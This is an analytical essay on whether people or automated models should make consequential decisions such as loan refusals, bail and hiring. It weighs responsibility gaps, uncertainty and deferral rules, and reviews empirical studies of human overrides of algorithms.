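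Suppose the lender had to pay £500 for every wrongful refusal, whether a person or a model made it. The officers' 25 wrongful refusals a day would cost it £250,000 over a month of twenty working days, and the model's ten a day would cost £100,000. A rule meant to compensate victims would therefore give the lender a reason to replace the officers with the model, provided that someone could tell which refusals were wrongful.

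Money does not satisfy everyone. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not content with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished. Some philosophers think a company can itself deserve blame, but punishing a company usually means fining it, dissolving it or going after the people who ran it.

A person could also take on responsibility without having done anything wrong. Parents apologise when their child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they could not have stopped it. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions a similar proposal by Goetze, that the people behind a system bear vicarious responsibility because they are morally entangled with what it does. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept what they call "blank check" responsibility in advance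 for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A general who volunteers to take the blame has at least made a choice, but it isn't obvious that agreeing to take blame is enough to deserve it.

All these arrangements need someone whom victims can find. A lender with an office and a bank account is relatively easy to find, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep running after their owner has died, or whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies.

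In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues instead that some responsibility gaps are welcome when every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients may feel the burden of choosing between them for years. Letting a machine choose would spare the doctor that burden, and Danaher thinks this can be worth having no person to hold responsible. The argument seems weaker for lending, because refusing a loan is seldom tragic for the officer and a responsibility gap would mostly spare the lender complaints.

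### Answering without deciding

Even if we reject all of these replies and insist that a person must answer for every refusal, it does not follow that a person must decide every application.

A person can be accountable in Bovens's sense without having decided the case. Newspaper editors answer for articles they didn't write, and surgeons' employers answer for operations they never saw. The lender's credit director could answer for everything the model does, much as the UK's Senior Managers Regime already makes named people responsible for parts of a financial firm.

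Danaher warns that holding commanders responsible can go beyond what they deserve. He cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for crimes that his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A credit director who could not inspect the model, change it or switch it off would be in a somewhat similar position. So the demand for someone to answer for the result supports human authority, specifically authority over the model.

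Having a human decide also doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for the result. English courts have accepted since 1670 that they may not punish jurors for their verdict, and juries do not normally give reasons. A jury's verdict can send someone to prison for life without any juror having to explain why. Whether this arrangement is good or bad, it leaves a human decision with very little accountability.

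### Can anyone but the author answer?

A defender of human deciders could say that the credit director can only partly answer for the result. If the plumber asks why he was refused, the director can explain why the lender bought the model and which entries on the form raised his score. But nobody read his application and decided to refuse him, so nobody can tell him their reason for doing so. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute sets out a similar argument, that a machine asked why it did something can at best supply a history of causes, and somebody else has to supply the justification. Sparrow thinks that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

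On this view, only the author of a decision can fully answer for it. The argument holds even if a machine makes better decisions than a human would, because the machine's decisions would still have no author.

This argument proves less than it seems to, though, because many good answers give the reason for a rule. If a speed camera catches me doing 41 in a 30 zone, I can ask why I was fined and get a satisfactory answer, even though no one considered my case. Similarly, the director can tell the plumber that about 11% of applicants with his score default and that the lender's limit is 8%. He may object that this reason is about people like him rather than about him, but an officer who relied on the same figures would give him the same reason.

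Human decisions often lack a single author as well. For example, three loan officers, Ruth, Omar and Ben, might have to decide together whether to lend to a café owner. Their rule is to lend if her income is sufficient and her credit record is clean, and they vote on each condition separately. Ruth thinks she meets both conditions, Omar accepts only her income, and Ben accepts only her record. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the committee lends, although Omar and Ben would both have refused. If she defaults, it is hard to say whose decision it was.

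*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a formal result by Braham and van Hees about procedures of this kind. A procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility among its members must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome. Requiring one fully responsible author for every decision would therefore rule out many committees. A defender could instead require only that some human consider the case, whether or not anyone is responsible for the result. That is more reasonable, but it drops the requirement that each decision have an author.

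A later review can also give a decision a human author. If the plumber complains, and an officer reads his file afresh and upholds the refusal, the refusal becomes the officer's decision, and the officer can give reasons for it. A lender can correct a loan refusal a week later, usually with only modest harm, but nobody can give back a month in prison or undo a killing. The authorship argument for having a human decide in advance is therefore strongest when the harm is irreversible, and even then it depends on accepting that people are owed an author as well as a justified outcome.

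### The moral crumple zone

A person put in the loop may be blamed for a bad result without deserving it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the system and the organisations behind it.

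One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who were used to the aircraft doing most of the flying, lost control of it. The pilots made serious errors, but focusing on them can distract from the design that left the crew facing a confusing emergency with little warning.

A loan officer with 4.8 minutes per application could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the officer approves a refusal based on someone else's criminal record. Because the officer's name is on the decision, the lender can discipline the officer and leave the credit agency, the model and the board's staffing policy as they were. Officers may also accept the model's output without checking it adequately, which is called automation bias. If a human was required so that someone could fairly answer for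 the result, the lender has complied without achieving that purpose.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how restricting people's options affects how responsible they feel. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble and handed over to the participant, who had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every option, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

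In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they were responsible for it. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one action also gave lower ratings for having caused the crash and for understanding it. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups, but ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed between the groups with one action and six.

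Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against using sham choices to preserve that sense. In the first nine rounds of their experiment, the AI's restrictions improved accuracy only when they left participants one option, and so nothing to decide. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in accuracy.

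The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. In the last round, no participant could have saved the drone, yet those with six options felt more responsible for losing it than those with one. The six-option group had also crashed more drones in the first nine rounds, which may have affected their answers. The task was a simulation with no real consequences, and the participants were not trained overseers. Even so, the result should worry anyone who hopes to secure responsibility by adding a person with a few options, since having a choice may lead people to accept blame even when none of their options would have helped.

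## Does uncertainty that no data can remove call for a human decider?

No amount of data will make the future certain, but that uncertainty affects the loan officers' decisions as much as the model's. Whether it is a reason to prefer the officers depends partly on what "uncertainty" means, because the word covers at least four things and the case for a human decider is much stronger for some than for others.

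### Four kinds of uncertainty

A loan's outcome depends partly on chance. For example, the borrower's employer might close after the lender has paid out the loan. A lack of data is a different problem. If the lender has lent to only twelve beekeepers, its model will probably estimate their default rate badly, but a few thousand more loans to beekeepers would largely fix that.

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that apparent chance can turn into missing knowledge when a model takes in a new feature. For example, two loan applicants with identical forms may seem to differ only in luck until the lender asks how many months of rent they have saved.

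In other cases nobody has a probability to work with. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. His example of risk is a champagne maker who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and so can treat breakages as a cost of the business. Kay and King (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, similarly call uncertainty resolvable if we could look the answer up or describe it with a known probability distribution, and radical if we can do neither. Under radical uncertainty, we often don't know what kinds of things might happen.

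Most of the lender's 10,000 applications a month are similar enough to past ones that it can estimate the chance of default from its records. The exceptions might be applications from a kind of business that nobody has tried before, or every application in the first weeks of a pandemic.

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction because he thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Kay (2020), in a policy brief also called *Radical Uncertainty*, answers that rational people decline to bet on most things and say they don't know. A lender can't decline to bet, because refusing an applicant is also a bet. When it lends under its 8% rule, it acts as if the risk were below 8%, but that doesn't make the estimate a good one, whether an officer or a model makes the decision.

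Doubt about values is doubt about what should count, and it can remain when every probability is known. The lender may know that an applicant has a 9% chance of default and still wonder how much it should matter that she would lose the chance of a home if refused.

### The error that people and machines share

Take all the applicants whose files look the same. Let f be the true share of them who default and f̂ the model's estimate of that share. Y is 1 if an applicant defaults and 0 if not. If we imagine training the model many times on different samples of past loans, its expected squared error is

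E[(Y − f̂)²] = (E[f̂] − f)² + Var(f̂) + Var(Y)

The first term on the right is squared bias, which measures how far off the estimates are on average. The second is variance, which measures how much the estimates change from one training sample to another. Var(Y) is noise, the spread of outcomes around the true share.

Suppose the true share is 7%, and the estimates average 9% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Squared bias is 0.0004, variance is 0.0001 and noise is 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.0651. The total is 0.0656, and more than 99% of it is noise. An officer working from the same file would face the same noise. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this formula that combines bias and variance into "learning error", and applies it to any way of making predictions, including human expertise.

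The lender refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above 8%, so a model that puts these applicants at 9% leads it to refuse all of them, although their true risk is 7%. Better data would remove this error, which is under 1% of the total error but changes the decision in every one of these cases.

The amount of noise also depends on what is in the file. Lundberg and colleagues call noise irreducible because no new learning method can reduce it while the available facts stay the same. Someone who knows more than the file contains may face less noise, so an argument for a human decider also needs a premise about what people add.

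### How well can anyone predict a life?

The best-known evidence that lives are hard to predict comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017 and reported on in 2020. Researchers used survey data on more than 4,200 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts 160 submitted models, ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning, and all of them predicted poorly. For school grades, the best R² was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect.

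Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood and then dropped out of school after her father died. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because that term he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. Both events happened after the survey data ended at age nine, so those surveys could not have recorded them.

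In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search for accurate models using the same survey, and the predictions were still mostly poor. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes, and the median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected models did no better than guessing the average, and the median gain over a regression that used a single fact was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with household income reaching an R² of 0.53. They used standard methods and based these results on 2,121 families, half of their sample, holding back the other half for a later check. Newer methods or larger datasets might remove some of the error.

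Predictions with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have a 2% chance of default and half have a 12% chance, and the lender knows only which half each applicant is in. The R² of its predictions would be about 0.04, but under the 8% rule it would correctly lend to the low-risk half and refuse the other.

These studies also don't show that a teacher or a social worker would have predicted better. The Challenge came closest to testing this by comparing the models with a four-variable regression designed by an expert. The best models did only modestly better than the regression.

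### When should a machine pass a case on?

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) works out when a program should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. The program should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c. If c is 0.2 and the question has two possible answers, the program should answer only when it gives one of them a probability above 0.8, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the program's probabilities are wrong, this rule no longer gives the best trade-off between wrong answers and declined ones.

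Chow's rule ignores who answers next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that a fixed cost for declining amounts to assuming that the next decider is equally reliable on every case. They use the actual person's expected error instead, and allow for an extra cost each time the machine hands a case over. The machine should then defer only if

person's expected error + cost of review < machine's expected error

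Suppose the lender's model must decide whether a self-employed applicant's income is steady enough to count, and has a 0.45 chance of being wrong. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and a review by the officer adds a loss of 0.05. If the officer can call the applicant's accountant and has only a 0.30 chance of being wrong, the expected loss with review is 0.35, so the model should pass the case on. If the accountant can't be reached and the officer has a 0.43 chance of being wrong, the expected loss with review is 0.48. The model should then decide the case itself, even though the officer is slightly more accurate.

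If the 0.45 is pure chance, the officer also errs 0.45 of the time. The cost of review brings the total to 0.50, so the review wastes money. Under this rule, irreducible uncertainty is never a reason to hand a case to a person.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes declining to predict because a case is ambiguous from declining because it is unlike the training data. A loan officer may well know something about an unfamiliar kind of business, but there may be nobody who can predict the outcome of an ambiguous case. This should worry any lender that sends its officers the cases its model finds hardest. Even when a doctor or officer could in principle do better than the model, they may not. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, working with a doctor who is worse at it. The model should make the prediction there,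 even when it is uncertain.

Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treat deferring as one more answer a system can learn to give. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lets the system choose among experts who charge different fees, and buy extra information for them. Suppose a letter from the accountant costs 0.04 and would cut the officer's error from 0.43 to 0.33. The total would then be 0.42, so it is worth buying the letter and passing the case to the officer.

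The officer's error rate also depends on how many cases the model passes on. If it passes on 50 a day, the five officers have 48 minutes for each, but if it passes on all 500, they have 4.8 minutes. An error rate of 0.30 measured at the slower pace may not hold at the faster one.

Deferral gives people authority only where they improve the result, so it is a temporary requirement. It could still last longer than average error rates suggest, because a model that makes fewer mistakes than the officers overall may make more on some recognisable type of case. The lender would then reduce mistakes by passing those cases to the officers.

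### People notice the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described what may be the best reason for keeping a person involved. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, nobody would stick with the formula. We wouldn't blame its designer for leaving out broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in most data. But formulas did at least as well as clinicians in nearly all of the twenty or so studies Meehl reviewed, and he wasn't arguing that we should generally trust clinicians over formulas.

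Lundberg and colleagues found something like broken-leg cases in their interviews. For example, a girl they call Lola seemed to owe a lot to her social network, which the survey had not measured. But they found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall. This suggests that the decisive facts differ from family to family, as the broken-leg argument assumes. The interviews are weaker evidence that anyone would have noticed those facts beforehand, because people find it much easier to say what mattered once they know the outcome.

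*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether experts use information that isn't in the data. The test pairs patients with nearly identical records, swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs at random, and repeats this many times. If the doctors used only what was in the records, the swapped decisions should fit the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. For emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, the test gave strong evidence that they used information not included in a standard risk score. The score was still arguably more accurate than the doctors.

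A person can have valuable information and still be the worse decider. Suppose that for five of the day's 500 applicants, the model's data lacks a decisive fact, such as a job that starts on Monday. The officers spot four of these, but they also think they see decisive facts in twenty other files. If they overrule the model on those twenty and it was right about most of them, they do more harm than good.

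*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that when people have information missing from an algorithm's training data, there is reason to think that no algorithm can make their expertise unnecessary. That is plausible while the information stays missing, but an officer who hears about the new job could add it to the file, or the applicant could send in the offer letter for a language model to read. Knight saw a similar overlap in insurance, where he doubted that adjusting rates by judgment for special circumstances was ultimately different from dividing customers into finer classes.

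To support the premise, the lender could run Alur's test on its own officers and then check that using their knowledge improves decisions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which adapts the test to college advisers, treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient for showing expertise. The premise would fail if the officers' views added nothing to the file, or if a model with the same letters and phone notes did as well. Even if the premise held, the officers would not necessarily need the power to decide. They could report broken legs and leave the decisions to the model, unless they were also better than the model at judging how much an unexpected fact should matter.

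### People cope better with change

According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), machine learning works best when the past looks like the future. Suppose a car factory announces on Monday that it will close, and 40 of its workers apply for loans on Tuesday. The lending model's data show reliable people with steady wages, but any loan officer who has read the news knows that the wages are about to stop.

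But loan officers also learned their jobs under the old conditions, and they may overreact to bad news. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adapts the deferral rule to experts whose reliability changes over time, since a person who was the better choice last year may not be now. The lender could compare the officers with the model on applications from the first months after a shock, before the model was retrained. The officers would have to do better than both that model and one with access to the news.

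They might pass that test, at least for a while. Even then, officers shouldn't necessarily decide each case, because the closure affects all 40 workers in much the same way. The board could change the rule for them, or pause the model until it knew more. If five officers each allowed for the closure separately, they might produce five different policies.

### People can change the goal

The lender's 8% limit reflects a value judgment. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender £800 and a default costs it £9,200. If p is the chance of default, the lender breaks even when 800 × (1 − p) equals 9,200 × p, which gives p = 8%. If the board decides that each repaid loan is worth another £300 because it helped somebody get a home, the limit rises to 1,100 divided by 10,300, or about 10.7%. Applicants with a 9% or 10% chance of default now get loans, although the predictions haven't changed.

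The board could not determine from any record of past defaults whether £300 is the right figure. This makes doubt about values the hardest of the four kinds of uncertainty to hand over to a machine. The doubt also remains in the better-machine case, because a machine that does better on every measured outcome could still be optimising for the wrong ones.

However, the board can set the £300 figure without reading any applications, as Li and colleagues would recommend. If each officer chose their own figure, two applicants with the same 9% risk could get different answers depending on who opened the file.

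One argument for having a person decide every case is that we often discover what we value only when we meet a particular case. A board that has never thought about carers may see the problem with its income rule only when somebody reads the application of a man who left work to look after his father. This is a good reason for people to read some applications and to be able to stop a refusal while the board reconsiders. It would require a person to decide every case only if the conflicts between values were so particular that no general rule could settle them, even after people had seen many examples. Evidence of such conflicts would be cases where people agreed on all the facts and probabilities but still disagreed about what to do, and where they soon rejected the results of every rule they drew up. Such conflicts seem more likely in sentencing or end-of-life care than in lending.

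### Waiting, small steps and simple rules

Deep uncertainty might also be a reason to distrust any confident decider, human or machine. Knight thought people believed especially strongly in their own luck when they were betting on their own judgment. Kay recommends plans that are good enough across many possible futures over plans that are best if one forecast comes true. He wants systems with more slack than seems necessary, in which one part can fail without bringing down the rest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, he notes, the people running banks handed "surplus" capital back to shareholders.

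Kay prefers human thinking because he believes that people handle badly defined problems by asking what is going on and building a story that explains it, and that this has worked better for them than numerical probabilities. He may be right about the past, but an officer can tell a convincing story about an applicant and be wrong. His argument also depends on people being more skilled than machines at explaining a situation, so if a machine were better at it, the same argument would be a reason to prefer the machine.

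Some choices let the decider learn more before committing fully. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible and more information is coming, keeping options open has a value of its own. Suppose a woman wants to borrow £20,000 for a kind of business nobody has tried. The lender could advance £2,000 now and the rest in six months if trade goes well. If the business fails early, the lender loses at most £2,000. A program could follow this policy as easily as a loan officer could.

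Waiting can do harm, though, often to people who did not choose to wait. A buyer may lose the house while the lender gathers information, and a defendant jailed for weeks until the court knows more cannot get that time back.

Simple rules may be a better answer where predictions are poor. Cantrell and colleagues found that a regression on one fact usually predicted almost as well as the best of thousands of models. Where that is true, a lender gives up little accuracy by using a rule short enough for applicants to understand and dispute. The rule would have to bind the officers as well as the model, because the future is always uncertain, and an officer who could set the rule aside for that reason could do so in every case.

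## Does giving a person the final say make decisions better?

Loan officers who can overrule the lender's model will correct some of its mistakes and add others. Suppose the model proposes 150 refusals a day and ten of them are mistakes. If the officers overturned 15 refusals at random, they would on average correct one mistake and make 14 new ones. When a wrong refusal and a wrong loan are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

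Testing whether people choose their overrides well requires comparing the machine alone with a person who sees its answer and can reject it. Many studies make a different comparison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how seeing it affects a judge's decisions. A score could predict better than judges do and still not improve decisions if judges ignore it.

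### Accuracy of predictions

Meehl's 1954 review led to many studies comparing the accuracy of experts and formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 of them, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to success at college. The formulas and other fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced experts did no better relative to the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

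The average hides differences between fields. Formulas for diagnosing illness, for example, have rarely beaten doctors in the few direct comparisons.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. Nobody learns how a rejected job applicant would have performed, or what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

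Suppose that last month the officers refused 100 applicants whom the model rated as safe. The lender wants to know whether the officers noticed real signs of risk in those files. It can't find out by assuming that these applicants would have repaid as often as borrowers with the same scores, because that assumption is false if the officers did notice such signs.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges in a large American city with an algorithm, and shows how much the result can depend on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Under the two extreme assumptions, that none of them would have misbehaved or that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

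If loan applications are randomly assigned to officers, a lenient officer and a strict one see the same mix of people, so researchers can use the lenient officer's loans to estimate how the strict officer's extra refusals would have turned out. Economists have used this method with bail judges. It is less informative about defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails, and for them researchers have to extrapolate or try different assumptions.

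A study can also give a misleading picture of human decisions if it measures the wrong goal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that sentencing judges weigh punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a judge who jails a low-risk burglar may have predicted the risk correctly. Bail decisions are a fairer test because the law in the places studied limits judges mostly to considering whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

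### How long new employees stay

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was expensive because the firms spent weeks training each worker, and half of those who left did so within 99 days. The firms brought in an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but left managers free to hire whomever they preferred. Sites adopted the test at different times, which allowed a comparison between workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

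Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, where a manager hired an applicant while one the test rated higher went unhired. Their data covered 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had mostly made exceptions because they knew something the test did not measure, those who made more should have had better results.

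The study was observational, and its data did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The comparison does adjust for location, the local job market and the mix of applicants. Hoffman and colleagues could also observe outcomes for some passed-over applicants, because managers hired them in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a yellow applicant stayed 4% longer than that applicant, though this estimate is imprecise. Those passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant.

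At the six firms with data on output per hour, the managers' exceptions brought no sizeable gain in productivity. This gives little support to the idea that managers were choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner. Hoffman and colleagues warn, however, that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled or complicated jobs.

### What defendants do on bail

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of about 758,000 bail cases in New York City to build and test a program that predicts misconduct, mainly missed court dates. They estimate that letting the program choose whom to jail could have reduced misconduct by 14.4% to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. The lower figures rest on the worst-case assumption that everyone the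 judges jailed would have committed misconduct if released.

The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as defendants with a 48% risk. They put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious. A program trained only to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that the judges were treating noise as information.

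According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ashesh Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data and reached a more cautious conclusion. Using weaker assumptions about what judges want, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions where those mistakes occurred improved results. Replacing all their decisions could improve or worsen results, depending on the weight a city gives to avoiding jailing people compared with preventing offenses.

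Kleinberg's program never advised a real judge, but Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in which 62 judges received an algorithm's advice and could overrule it. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Some judges may have wanted to jail more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers did, which is a policy difference rather than an error, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as that judge.

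Measured this way, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

### A trial with and without the score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge decided whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require a cash deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw risk scores from the Public Safety Assessment, which are based on the person's age and criminal history, and a recommendation based on those scores.

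Randomising whether the judge sees the score lets a trial measure the difference in unnecessary cash demands between the two groups despite the missing outcomes, though not the total in either group. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would behave well if released on a signature. The judge releases 720 of these people on a signature with the score, and 700 without it. Whatever the unknown number is, the judge without the score has demanded cash unnecessarily from 20 more people.

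In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made about as many errors of each kind as before. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect, but reported tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

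Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. This seems to contradict the other bail studies, but the tool's cut-off may explain some of the difference. Among cases where the judge did not see the score, the tool recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25.2%. Only about 5% of defendants in the trial were linked to new violent crime. If violence were the only concern, even a tool that ranked defendants perfectly would have been wrong about more than 30% of them at that cut-off. Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin result is therefore a good reason not to let that tool decide with that cut-off, but weaker evidence that the judge was better at telling dangerous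 people from harmless ones.

Other court evidence suggests that risk tools have small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which using these tools was associated with somewhat less jailing and reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Experiments with people and AI together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 measured effects from a wider range of experiments, 106 in all, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

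Combining people with AI tended to produce better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The combination showed losses on average in tasks where people made decisions, and did significantly better in tasks where they created something. When the AI is better, we should therefore expect giving a person the final say to reduce accuracy somewhat, unless the arrangement differs from those in most of these experiments.

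All of this research studies old systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most risk tools in use are built on traditional statistics. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model in place of the judge, and it performed worse, but models from 2024 are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

Two studies from 2025 tested more recent models, though not current ones. Korom and colleagues followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and raised warnings. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study supports giving clinicians a model's help, but they always had the final say and the model never decided alone for any group of patients, so the study didn't test whether human final say improves on the model's own decisions.

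OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the lender's question. Doctors wrote answers to health queries, sometimes by editing a model's drafts. Their edits improved drafts from models released in August and September 2024, but not drafts from models released in April 2025. The study scored answers against criteria that doctors had set and did not follow any patients. It still suggests that evidence that human correction helps can become outdated within a year.

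### Does the person really decide?

People in most of these studies used their power to disagree, but in many workplaces they may have little chance to. If the lender's five officers each take an hour of breaks, each has 420 minutes for 100 files, or 4.2 minutes a file. If a proper check, which includes reading the bank statements and calling the employer, takes 15 minutes, an officer could do 28 a day. The lender would need 18 officers to check all 500 applications. Its five could check 140 and would have to pass the other 360 without a proper check.

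In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail hearings generally last less than five minutes, and the judge has usually decided beforehand from the written report.

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna seem to have spent far less time on each case than the loan officers' 4.2 minutes. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system that flagged claims where the treatment did not match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses, and passed them to company doctors to sign off. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that nobody went without care because the reviews concerned treatment patients had already received. But a doctor cannot read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the system was in effect deciding the claims, even though the doctors had formal authority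 over them.

Michigan offers a rare comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It checked records for mismatches, sent claimants questionnaires, and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not reply in time. According to newspaper reports in 2017, the state's own review found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the system alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part.

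The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but that doesn't prove they caused the improvement. Cases weren't assigned at random, and staff may have handled the ones where a claimant had replied and the facts were clearer. Their 44% error rate was also still high, and roughly 10,000 people were falsely accused of fraud after a state employee had been involved in the case. The staff worked with the same faulty records and the same rules about what counted as fraud, and correcting those would have helped more people than requiring another person's approval.

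#### Agreeing too easily

Automation bias can affect skilled people who have enough time. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists correctly classified 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

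Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the court studies that judges over-rely on risk scores. Judges often reject them, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentencing shrank over time. One possible reason is that judges are used to being in charge and have their own views about crime, whereas a radiologist may see the machine as a second expert. A rule meant to stop officials from deferring too much could do harm in courtrooms where judges already overrule good advice too often.

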